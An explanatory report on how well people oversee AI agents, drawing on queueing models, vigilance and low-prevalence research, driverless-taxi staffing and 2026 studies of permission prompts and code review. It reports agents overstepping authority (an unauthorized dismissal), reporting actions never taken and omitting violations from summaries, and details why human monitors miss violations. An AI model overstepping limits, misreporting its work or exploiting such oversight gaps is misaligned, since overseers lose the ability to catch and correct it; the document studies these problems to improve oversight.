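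In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. It was 18% to 31% lower than under three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task first. A better comparison is with a policy that weighs each agent's costs carefully but ignores the other agents. Compared with that policy, the method saved an average of only 2.3% with four tasks but 12.1% with 48.

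Wang and colleagues then ran the method with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which had to choose suppliers for four purchases at a time. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the method cost 11.2% less on average than the policy that ignores other agents. That average comes from only ten sets of purchases, and the savings varied widely between them. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same.

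This model covers only part of an overseer's work. It assumes that every answer is correct and that each agent identifies what it is missing and never acts on a guess. The GPT-5.5 agent that carried out an unauthorized dismissal would never have joined this queue, so its overseer would have had to find the violation by checking.

### What people step in for

Agents also take up people's time in ways that a violation rate does not measure. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded cases where it was simply not capable enough. A language model, which they tested against human labels, found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. They sorted the failures into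 23 types in seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common type in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| False accounts of the work | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%) |
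| Poor manners and judgement towards the user | 6.8% | Unjustified confidence (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | (single type) |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | (single type) |

In the largest group of failures, agents mostly repeat themselves without making progress, waste resources or stop too early. Such an agent may not break any rule, but someone still has to notice and restart it. Needless requests for permission made up only 1.2% of the failures, and consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2%.

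Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21%, while poor use of time and resources became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them larger tasks. If so, some of the time saved by better compliance goes into supervising longer jobs.

These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often each failure happens. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated descriptions of five types of failure. How often a type came up on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. Eleven of the 17 users asked about agents that keep running without making progress had seen this happen, compared with five of the 17 asked about agents bypassing a security control. Users expected the types they rated as more severe to be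 harder to notice.

Most of the remedies users described add to interaction time. The most common long-term change, at 36%, was to rewrite the agent's instructions. After false reports, users tended to check the work by hand. One participant whose agent had gone beyond its task reviewed every change, discarded them all and made the original fix by hand, which matches the worked example's assumption about repair.

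### Driverless taxis

Some driverless taxi companies have published staffing figures for the people who assist their cars, which is rare for automated systems. When a car's software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, it contacts a remote assistant, who gives advice but usually does not steer.

Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports figures that the taxi company Cruise gave in late 2023, after it took its fleet off the road because of a serious collision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars.

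| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per assistant on duty | 15–20 | About 43 |
| Share of driving time with remote help | 2–4% | Not published |
| Distance between requests | 4–5 miles | Not published |

The attention demand of one car is the share of its driving time with remote help. At 2% to 4%, the formula gives a fan-out of 25 to 50 cars per assistant, but Cruise assigned each assistant only 15 to 20, which would have kept them busy between 30% and 80% of the time. Queueing theory recommends this kind of spare capacity when a car may be blocking a street while it waits, although Cruise did not say how it chose the number of cars.

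Waymo's figures do not allow the same test. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo's figures do limit how much time those staff can spend on each ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time, so the average is at most 1.8 minutes per ride.

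Waymo has more than twice as many cars per assistant as Cruise had, but this does not prove that its cars need half as much help, because Waymo's 3,000 cars include parked and charging ones. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so at an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 cars would be driving at any moment. That is 23 per assistant, which is close to Cruise's ratio, though Cruise may have counted parked cars too.

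Both companies reach these ratios because assistants respond to requests and do not check each ride. The nearest equivalent in the worked example is the overseer who gives instructions but checks nothing. If Waymo had someone review each ride for one minute, it would need about 40 more people on duty at all times.

A system that relies on requests catches a violation only if the car sends a request and the remote assistant answers correctly. According to Senator Markey's office, a National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

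## What happens to human attention when violations are rare?

The fan-out calculation assumes a fixed catch rate, but people miss a larger share of violations as violations become rarer. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when they have been watching for a long time, when targets are rare, when they have come to trust a system, and when most alarms prove false. Much of the evidence comes from radar, X-ray images, cockpit simulations and hospitals.

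### Time on watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

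*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A manager who only tells overseers to stay alert should therefore expect little improvement.

The decrement can also begin much sooner. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, volunteers judged 900 items in 18 minutes. Their ability to tell targets from other items fell sharply, with an effect size of 1.09. The decline was smaller among volunteers who received periodic feedback, with an effect size of 0.40.

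Watching for rare violations is tiring, even though it looks restful. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that people find vigilance tasks mentally demanding and feel more stressed after them. An overseer who has watched an agent for 30 minutes may therefore be less fit to check the next job, an effect the worked example leaves out.

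### Lost sensitivity or a stricter standard

Researchers disagree about what declines during a watch. Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before they report one). A tired overseer who has lost sensitivity might no longer notice that a payment lacks a second signature. If their criterion has become stricter instead, they might notice something odd about the signature and let it pass.

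In principle, false alarms can distinguish lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion, because lost sensitivity produces fewer hits and more false alarms, while a stricter criterion produces fewer of both. But most people in vigilance experiments raise hardly any false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* points out that the number then has almost no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as lost sensitivity.

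Two experiments published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, and later reviews have also disagreed. In the 1970s, most studies found a stricter criterion and little or no loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a fairly large average loss of sensitivity (0.71) across many kinds of task.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that such losses of sensitivity may be an artefact of too few false alarms. They had volunteers watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added lures, the names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets. A comparison of responses to targets and lures showed that the volunteers had become more reluctant to report a target, but their sensitivity had not fallen.

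Fraulini and colleagues dispute the theory and methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research, and they think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses entirely. They also describe a newer method that varies signal strength. One experiment using it found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses (moments when a person fails to respond at all). Applying it to another, larger data set revealed lapses where an earlier analysis had found lost sensitivity.

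An employer's remedy depends on why the overseer misses violations. An overseer whose criterion has become too strict could be told to report anything doubtful, though this would produce more false alarms. That instruction would not help an overseer whose mind has wandered and who needs a break or a shorter shift. The dispute over the cause matters most for live watching and long runs of permission prompts. A person who reviews a finished job can stop, rest and reread the record, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had one chance to see each double step.

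### Rare targets

People also miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, in which the signals are brief, with the work of airport screeners and radiologists, who examine images that stay in view until they choose to move on.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays, and varied how many images contained a tool. The last column of the table applies the miss rates to 1,000 images.

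| Images with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of violations when violations are rarer, reduces the benefit of better compliance but does not cancel it. If an agent cut its violations from 100 to 10 per 1,000 jobs and the overseers' miss rate rose from 16% to 30%, the number of missed violations would fall from 16 to 3. That is about a fivefold improvement, compared with tenfold if the miss rate had stayed the same.

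*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation with two thresholds. One is how much evidence people need before they call something a target, which rises when targets are rare. The other, the quitting threshold, is how long they search before they decide that nothing is there. In the worked example, a reviewer who stopped after 12 minutes instead of 24 would catch 63% of violations instead of 86%, even though the reviewer was no worse at spotting them.

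One objection is that the volunteers were pressing the "no target" key out of habit. People caught many of their mistakes in an experiment that let them correct their last response, which suggests that they had seen the target but answered too fast. Wolfe's group replied with an experiment using more realistic luggage images, where people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

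Evidence from experienced professionals also suggests that people don't miss rare targets merely through a slip of the finger. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. AuntMinnie's *Cancer's rarity may lead to mammography misses* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. The session also differed from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

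Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, with an average effect size of 1.80, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true effect may be smaller than 1.80, because shifts were larger in small studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

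The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Overseers of AI agents seldom get such feedback, since a missed violation may be discovered months later or never. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how often they miss violations.

Without feedback, people sometimes make the opposite error and flag too much. In experiments, volunteers sorting items into categories widened a category as clear examples of it became rare. An overseer applying a vague rule might begin to flag harmless actions when real violations become rare. This would increase checking time but would not cause the overseer to miss violations.

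One kind of violation can be rare even if violations in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So an overseer who is good at catching an agent's usual lapses may still miss an unusual one, such as an unauthorized dismissal among hundreds of formatting errors.

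The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including pairing searchers and making people answer more slowly. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

### Trust built by experience

People check a system less when it has usually worked, which researchers call automation complacency. In the best-known experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers handle steering and fuel in a simplified flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers then had to notice and correct.

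The system's reliability stayed constant for one group, at 87.5% for some volunteers and about 56% for others. For the second group, it switched between those levels every ten minutes. Volunteers caught 82% of the failures when reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. In another experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. Complacency therefore depended on having other work, which an overseer with several agents always has.

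In Molloy and Parasuraman's follow-up (1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the volunteers who were doing several tasks at once noticed the failure. They were less likely to notice it if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, so time on watch and trust in the automation can together make people miss failures.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice steer a decision without properly checking other information. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) discusses earlier studies in which volunteers supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and between 21% and 75% of volunteers, depending on the study, accepted a wrong diagnosis.

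In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, most volunteers had not checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake made by the aid advising them, although two to four readings were enough for most faults. Volunteers who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who had not. A failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did.

Some volunteers who accepted wrong advice had looked at the readings that contradicted it, but they either discounted what they saw or failed to take it in. A record that an overseer opened the right file is therefore weak evidence that the overseer checked it. The risk of accepting a false report is considerable with AI agents, which often claim to have followed a handbook when they have not.

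### When checking less is rational

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that researchers can't diagnose complacency from a missed failure alone. Someone monitoring several things should look less often at the reliable ones, and will then sometimes miss a failure even if they divide their attention perfectly. In their view, a person is complacent only if they check the system less often than an ideal observer would.

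In the worked example, catching a violation avoids a loss of 1,260 minutes and requires a 60-minute repair, for a saving of 1,200 minutes. If a violation is present, the first minute of checking has about a 1 in 12 chance of finding it. At a violation rate of 2%, that minute saves an average of 2 minutes (2% × 1/12 × 1,200). Each further minute saves less, and after about 8 minutes, another minute of checking saves less than a minute.

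An ideal overseer would stop there and catch only 50% of violations. By the same reasoning, if the violation rate were 18%, the overseer would check for about 35 minutes and catch 94%. A fall in the catch rate from 94% to 50% could therefore reflect good judgement rather than inattention.

The low-prevalence effect can be defended in the same way. AuntMinnie reports that Wolfe called it "adaptive in most real-world settings", where people should hesitate to announce that they have seen something very rare. Mammography is an exception because a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm.

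Some of the evidence for complacency holds up against the objection. In the flight simulation, both groups faced about the same average number of failures, so a difference in failure rates cannot explain why one group caught 82% and the other 33%. The life-support studies also meet Moray and Inagaki's demand for a benchmark, since they compare the readings a volunteer opened with the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. But that benchmark is complete verification, and whether it was worth the effort depends on the consequences of a mistake, which are small for volunteers in a simulation.

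Even rational overseers may check less than their employer wants. The 8-minute check is ideal only for someone who bears the whole loss of 1,260 minutes. An overseer who bears none of it saves time by not checking at all.

### Handing over more of the task

Eighteen experiments had compared how people performed with different degrees of automation by 2014. Automation can take over several stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages.

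The table gives the pooled results as Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| As the degree of automation rises | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person has to take over after a breakdown | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
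| Awareness of what is going on | −0.29 |

More automation helped in routine operation but hurt when the automation failed. The results for workload were mixed, and people in two experiments reported more work with more automation.

The trade-off was steepest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across the six experiments that spanned this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over after a breakdown. AI agents are well beyond this point, because they choose actions and carry them out. The −0.90 is uncertain because there were so few experiments. The pooling also used only the rank order of results and whether differences were statistically significant, so it does not show how much performance changed.

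These breakdowns also differed from most violations by AI agents because the automation stopped completely and a person had to do the task by hand. An agent that breaks a rule usually keeps working. The findings are therefore more relevant to repairing violations than to detecting them. An overseer who has lost track of a job may need more than the worked example's 60 minutes to fix it.

Keeping people involved in choosing actions may not be enough to make them check an automated aid. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student agreed. Students had trouble taking over only with the most automated aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three.

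### Alarms that are usually wrong

An overseer can rely on an automated monitor to raise an alarm, but people respond less to alarms that have often been false. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. If someone answers only a quarter of the alarms and can't tell which are real, they will miss about three-quarters of the real ones.

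In medicine, this problem is usually called alert fatigue. Hospital software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues) examined 22 systematic reviews of such alerts and found that only one stated how to measure alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews reported how often doctors overrode alerts, but only three reported how often the overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

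A high override rate is not necessarily a sign of fatigue, because doctors are right to dismiss irrelevant warnings. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which override rates varied widely between types of alert. Doctors were most often wrong when they overrode warnings about drug interactions, yet they overrode some other types more often. Tired doctors would probably dismiss every type at a similar rate. These doctors may instead have underestimated how serious drug interactions are. If so, showing fewer warnings would not help and could remove some that patients need.

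Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would be useful for permission prompts, which users of Claude Code nearly always approve. If 99% of an agent's actions break no rule, even a fully attentive user would approve nearly all of them. To detect fatigue, a researcher would need to know whether users had become less likely to refuse harmful actions.

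### Attention at high and moderate violation rates

The table compares two agents from the worked example. The assumptions are that one person spends 30 minutes on each finished job they check, and that a separate monitor catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of clean jobs.

| | 18% of jobs contain a violation | 2% of jobs contain a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the jobs one person checks | About two a day | About one every four days |
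| Share of single actions that break a rule | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of the monitor's flags that are right | 64% | 14% |

The first agent commits violations often enough to regularly remind a person reviewing its finished jobs that it is unreliable, so rarity does limited harm to the reviewer's attention. Most of the monitor's flags are worth answering. The main threat to attention is a long session, which can cause a vigilance decrement at any violation rate.

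Approving the same agent's actions one by one strains attention more. Only one prompt in 100 concerns a violation, which matches the rarest condition in the luggage experiment. The other 99 act as false alarms, so even an agent with a high violation rate can cause both the low-prevalence effect and the cry-wolf effect. When people review whole jobs instead, the share of items containing a violation is 18 times as high, even though the agent behaves the same way.

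With the second agent, all four problems can arise together. The reviewer goes days without seeing a violation and has good reason to trust the agent, and six out of seven flags are false. A person who approves actions one at a time is looking for one violation in 1,000, which is about as rare as the items that players mostly missed in the luggage game.

Missed violations can also increase an overseer's trust in the agent, because the jobs they occur in look clean. Catching them would have given the overseer a reason to check more carefully. If the reviewer of the second agent catches only half its violations, they will find one about every eight working days, and the agent will seem to break its rules in 1% of jobs instead of the true 2%.

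## Do people overseeing AI agents show the same lapses?

In studies published in 2026, people overseeing AI agents approved dangerous commands and accepted faulty work, and they may have grown less careful as a session went on. Fatigue and the rarity of faults explain only some of these lapses, because people also missed common faults, often after checks that could not have revealed them.

### One dangerous command

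Anthropic ran the largest of these studies before it made automated checks the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which would not run either way.

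The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Human review would have added little to the automated check. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

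With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and paid testers may want to finish quickly. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Because each tester met only one dangerous command, the study also could not test whether catching one makes a person more likely to catch the next.

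The decline over the session is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts, or whether it placed the command at random. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, those who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session.

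Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Users of Claude Code refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, a 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands late in a session would mean they barely distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product. It says automated checks make it practical to leave its models running for hours, so it benefits if customers conclude that human approval works badly. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that the check stops attacks hidden in web pages and files.

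### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic suggests that many Claude Code users click through permission prompts by reflex, but a 97% approval rate alone is not enough evidence of this. Suppose two users each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for harmful actions. Both approve 97%, but one refuses all 10 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, while the other refuses only one harmful action and 29 harmless ones. The tester study avoids this problem because the researchers knew which command the testers should have refused.

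A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. Refusals have therefore fallen from 7% to 3%, either because users became less careful or because agents made fewer requests worth refusing.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because they prefer another approach.

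Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safer alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, but users have to configure it for each new capability.

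People who turn off approval prompts can still oversee the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data from early 2026, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving every action and instead stepped in when something looked wrong.

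Some people approve harmful actions because the approval prompt gives them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even an attentive user would have no reason to refuse a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but can contain any code.

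People did better in a study that described actions in everyday language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. About 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport.

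Given the low-prevalence effect, detection should be better here, because 39% of the prompts deserved refusal. But the wording, kinds of action and session length also differed from Anthropic's study, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

Fewer prompts did not seem to make Yan's participants more careful. One group set rules in advance and then faced about 11 prompts instead of 18. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used.

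People also describe themselves as more careful than the participants in the tester study were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approved by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they read none of the agent's code when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work.

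Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit rather than a real preference. A system that predicts a user's decisions from past ones could therefore stop asking about deletions after a tired user approves a hundred of them.

### Checking work that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how 36 people reviewed an agent's finished code. Each person did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a hidden defect in another and had an obvious defect in the third. Built-in checks passed the code with the hidden defect and failed the code with the obvious one. The code had to pass these checks before participants could finish a task, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

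Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one, or 39%. Rarity cannot explain the misses, because a third of all tasks had a hidden defect. Participants were also unaware of the misses, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect.

Most participants did check the code. The table shows how far they got.

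| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, came from checks that were too general. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, might not reveal the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realize what the result meant.

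In the worked example, 24 minutes of review catches 86% of violations, assuming the reviewer looks where a violation could show up. If reviewers looked there in only 56% of jobs, as in 40 of these 71 tasks, the same 24 minutes would catch about 49%. Even with unlimited time, they would catch no more than 56%.

Participants took 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate the best ones lowest. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

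Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although each of those groups had only six or seven people. People who often used agents did no better or worse than those who rarely used them.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after an obvious one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second result comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well before an obvious failure (39%) as after one (40%). If the brief effect is real, it will rarely help with a mostly compliant agent. An agent that breaks rules in 2% of jobs averages 49 jobs without a violation before the next one, and any extra care would fade long before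 then.

Participants improved more from the first round to the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, with the share of hidden defects they fixed rising from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognized defects more often. Practice may account for part of the gain. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall 39% is not a general catch rate for people reviewing code.

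### How developers oversee agents at work

Dissanayake's participants reviewed one short function at a time, but developers at work may have to review changes across a large program. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning while it worked, relying instead on indirect cues that something was wrong, such as an unusually long run or conversation.

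The researchers suggest that developers rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Stepping in during a run was also inefficient. One developer found that a misdirected agent did not recover when given the right information, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Developers described doing most of their oversight after the agent had finished, using four shortcuts. The table lists each shortcut with evidence that it can fail.

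| Shortcut | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Agents in Shin's tests promised a procedure and then did something else |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The hidden defects in Dissanayake's study passed the built-in checks |
| Skimming the agent's output and summaries | Final reports in Lee's tests often left out violations |
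| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The least skilled programmers in Dissanayake's study missed the most defects |

Developers found agents' code harder to review than their own. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Agents also wrote a lot of it, and when an agent fixed one problem it might change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again. One developer delivered a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

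Some developers were stricter, including one who read and approved every line when the code belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Developers generally checked prototypes less carefully because mistakes there mattered less. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Moray and Inagaki similarly argued that a sensible operator looks less often at reliable equipment.

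Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the developers' habits may not carry over to longer tasks. The 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that some people do monitor agents during a task. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

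### Old lapses and new ones

If the decline in Anthropic's study is real, time on task affects people who approve agents' actions as it affected Mackworth's volunteers. But the testers missed a far larger share of targets than volunteers did in the hardest version of the luggage experiment. The luggage searchers knew what they were looking for, whereas the testers had come to do a coding task and nobody had told them to look out for dangerous commands. The testers were more like the volunteers in the flight simulation, who also had other work to do.

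The evidence for the low-prevalence effect is weaker. None of these studies varied how often an agent misbehaved while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence that rare violations are harder to catch still comes mainly from studies of luggage screening and mammogram reading.

Some people also look at evidence without taking it in. Some of Manzey's volunteers opened readings that contradicted the automated aid's advice but accepted the advice anyway, and some of Dissanayake's participants misread their own tests.

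Having to choose a useful check is largely new. In the older experiments, volunteers knew what a target looked like or had gauges that would reveal a fault. Someone overseeing an agent has to work out what could have gone wrong and how to check for it, often in a large amount of unfamiliar work. Breaks and shorter shifts may help a tired overseer stay alert, but they don't show the overseer what to check. Catch rates may therefore be poor even when violations are common, although the research on rarity would predict good detection in that case.

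### Do agents push people out of the loop?

A person is "in the loop" if they approve, correct or stop an automated system's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents makes people worse at this. Agents produce intermediate work faster than a person can review it. The person wants the job finished but must be ready to stop it, and repeated requests for approval wear down their attention. As the agent takes over more of the work, the person gets less practice and gradually loses the skills needed to judge it.

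The underlying problem is that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect how agents develop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and often judge agents by signals such as task completion and user disapproval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next overseer's job harder.

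The studies of prompts and code review support the claim that people often approve work they have not properly examined. There is less direct evidence that using agents erodes the skills needed for oversight. Frequent users in Dissanayake's study were no worse at finding defects, and participants improved between rounds, although a single session is too short to reveal a gradual loss of skill. None of these studies tested the predicted effect on training. Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study, which the paper cites several times, so the two sources are not independent.

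Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as the work unfolds. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, because people rarely study such material in detail. In Salerno's survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted permanent records of the agent's activity, although many already skipped some of the information they had.

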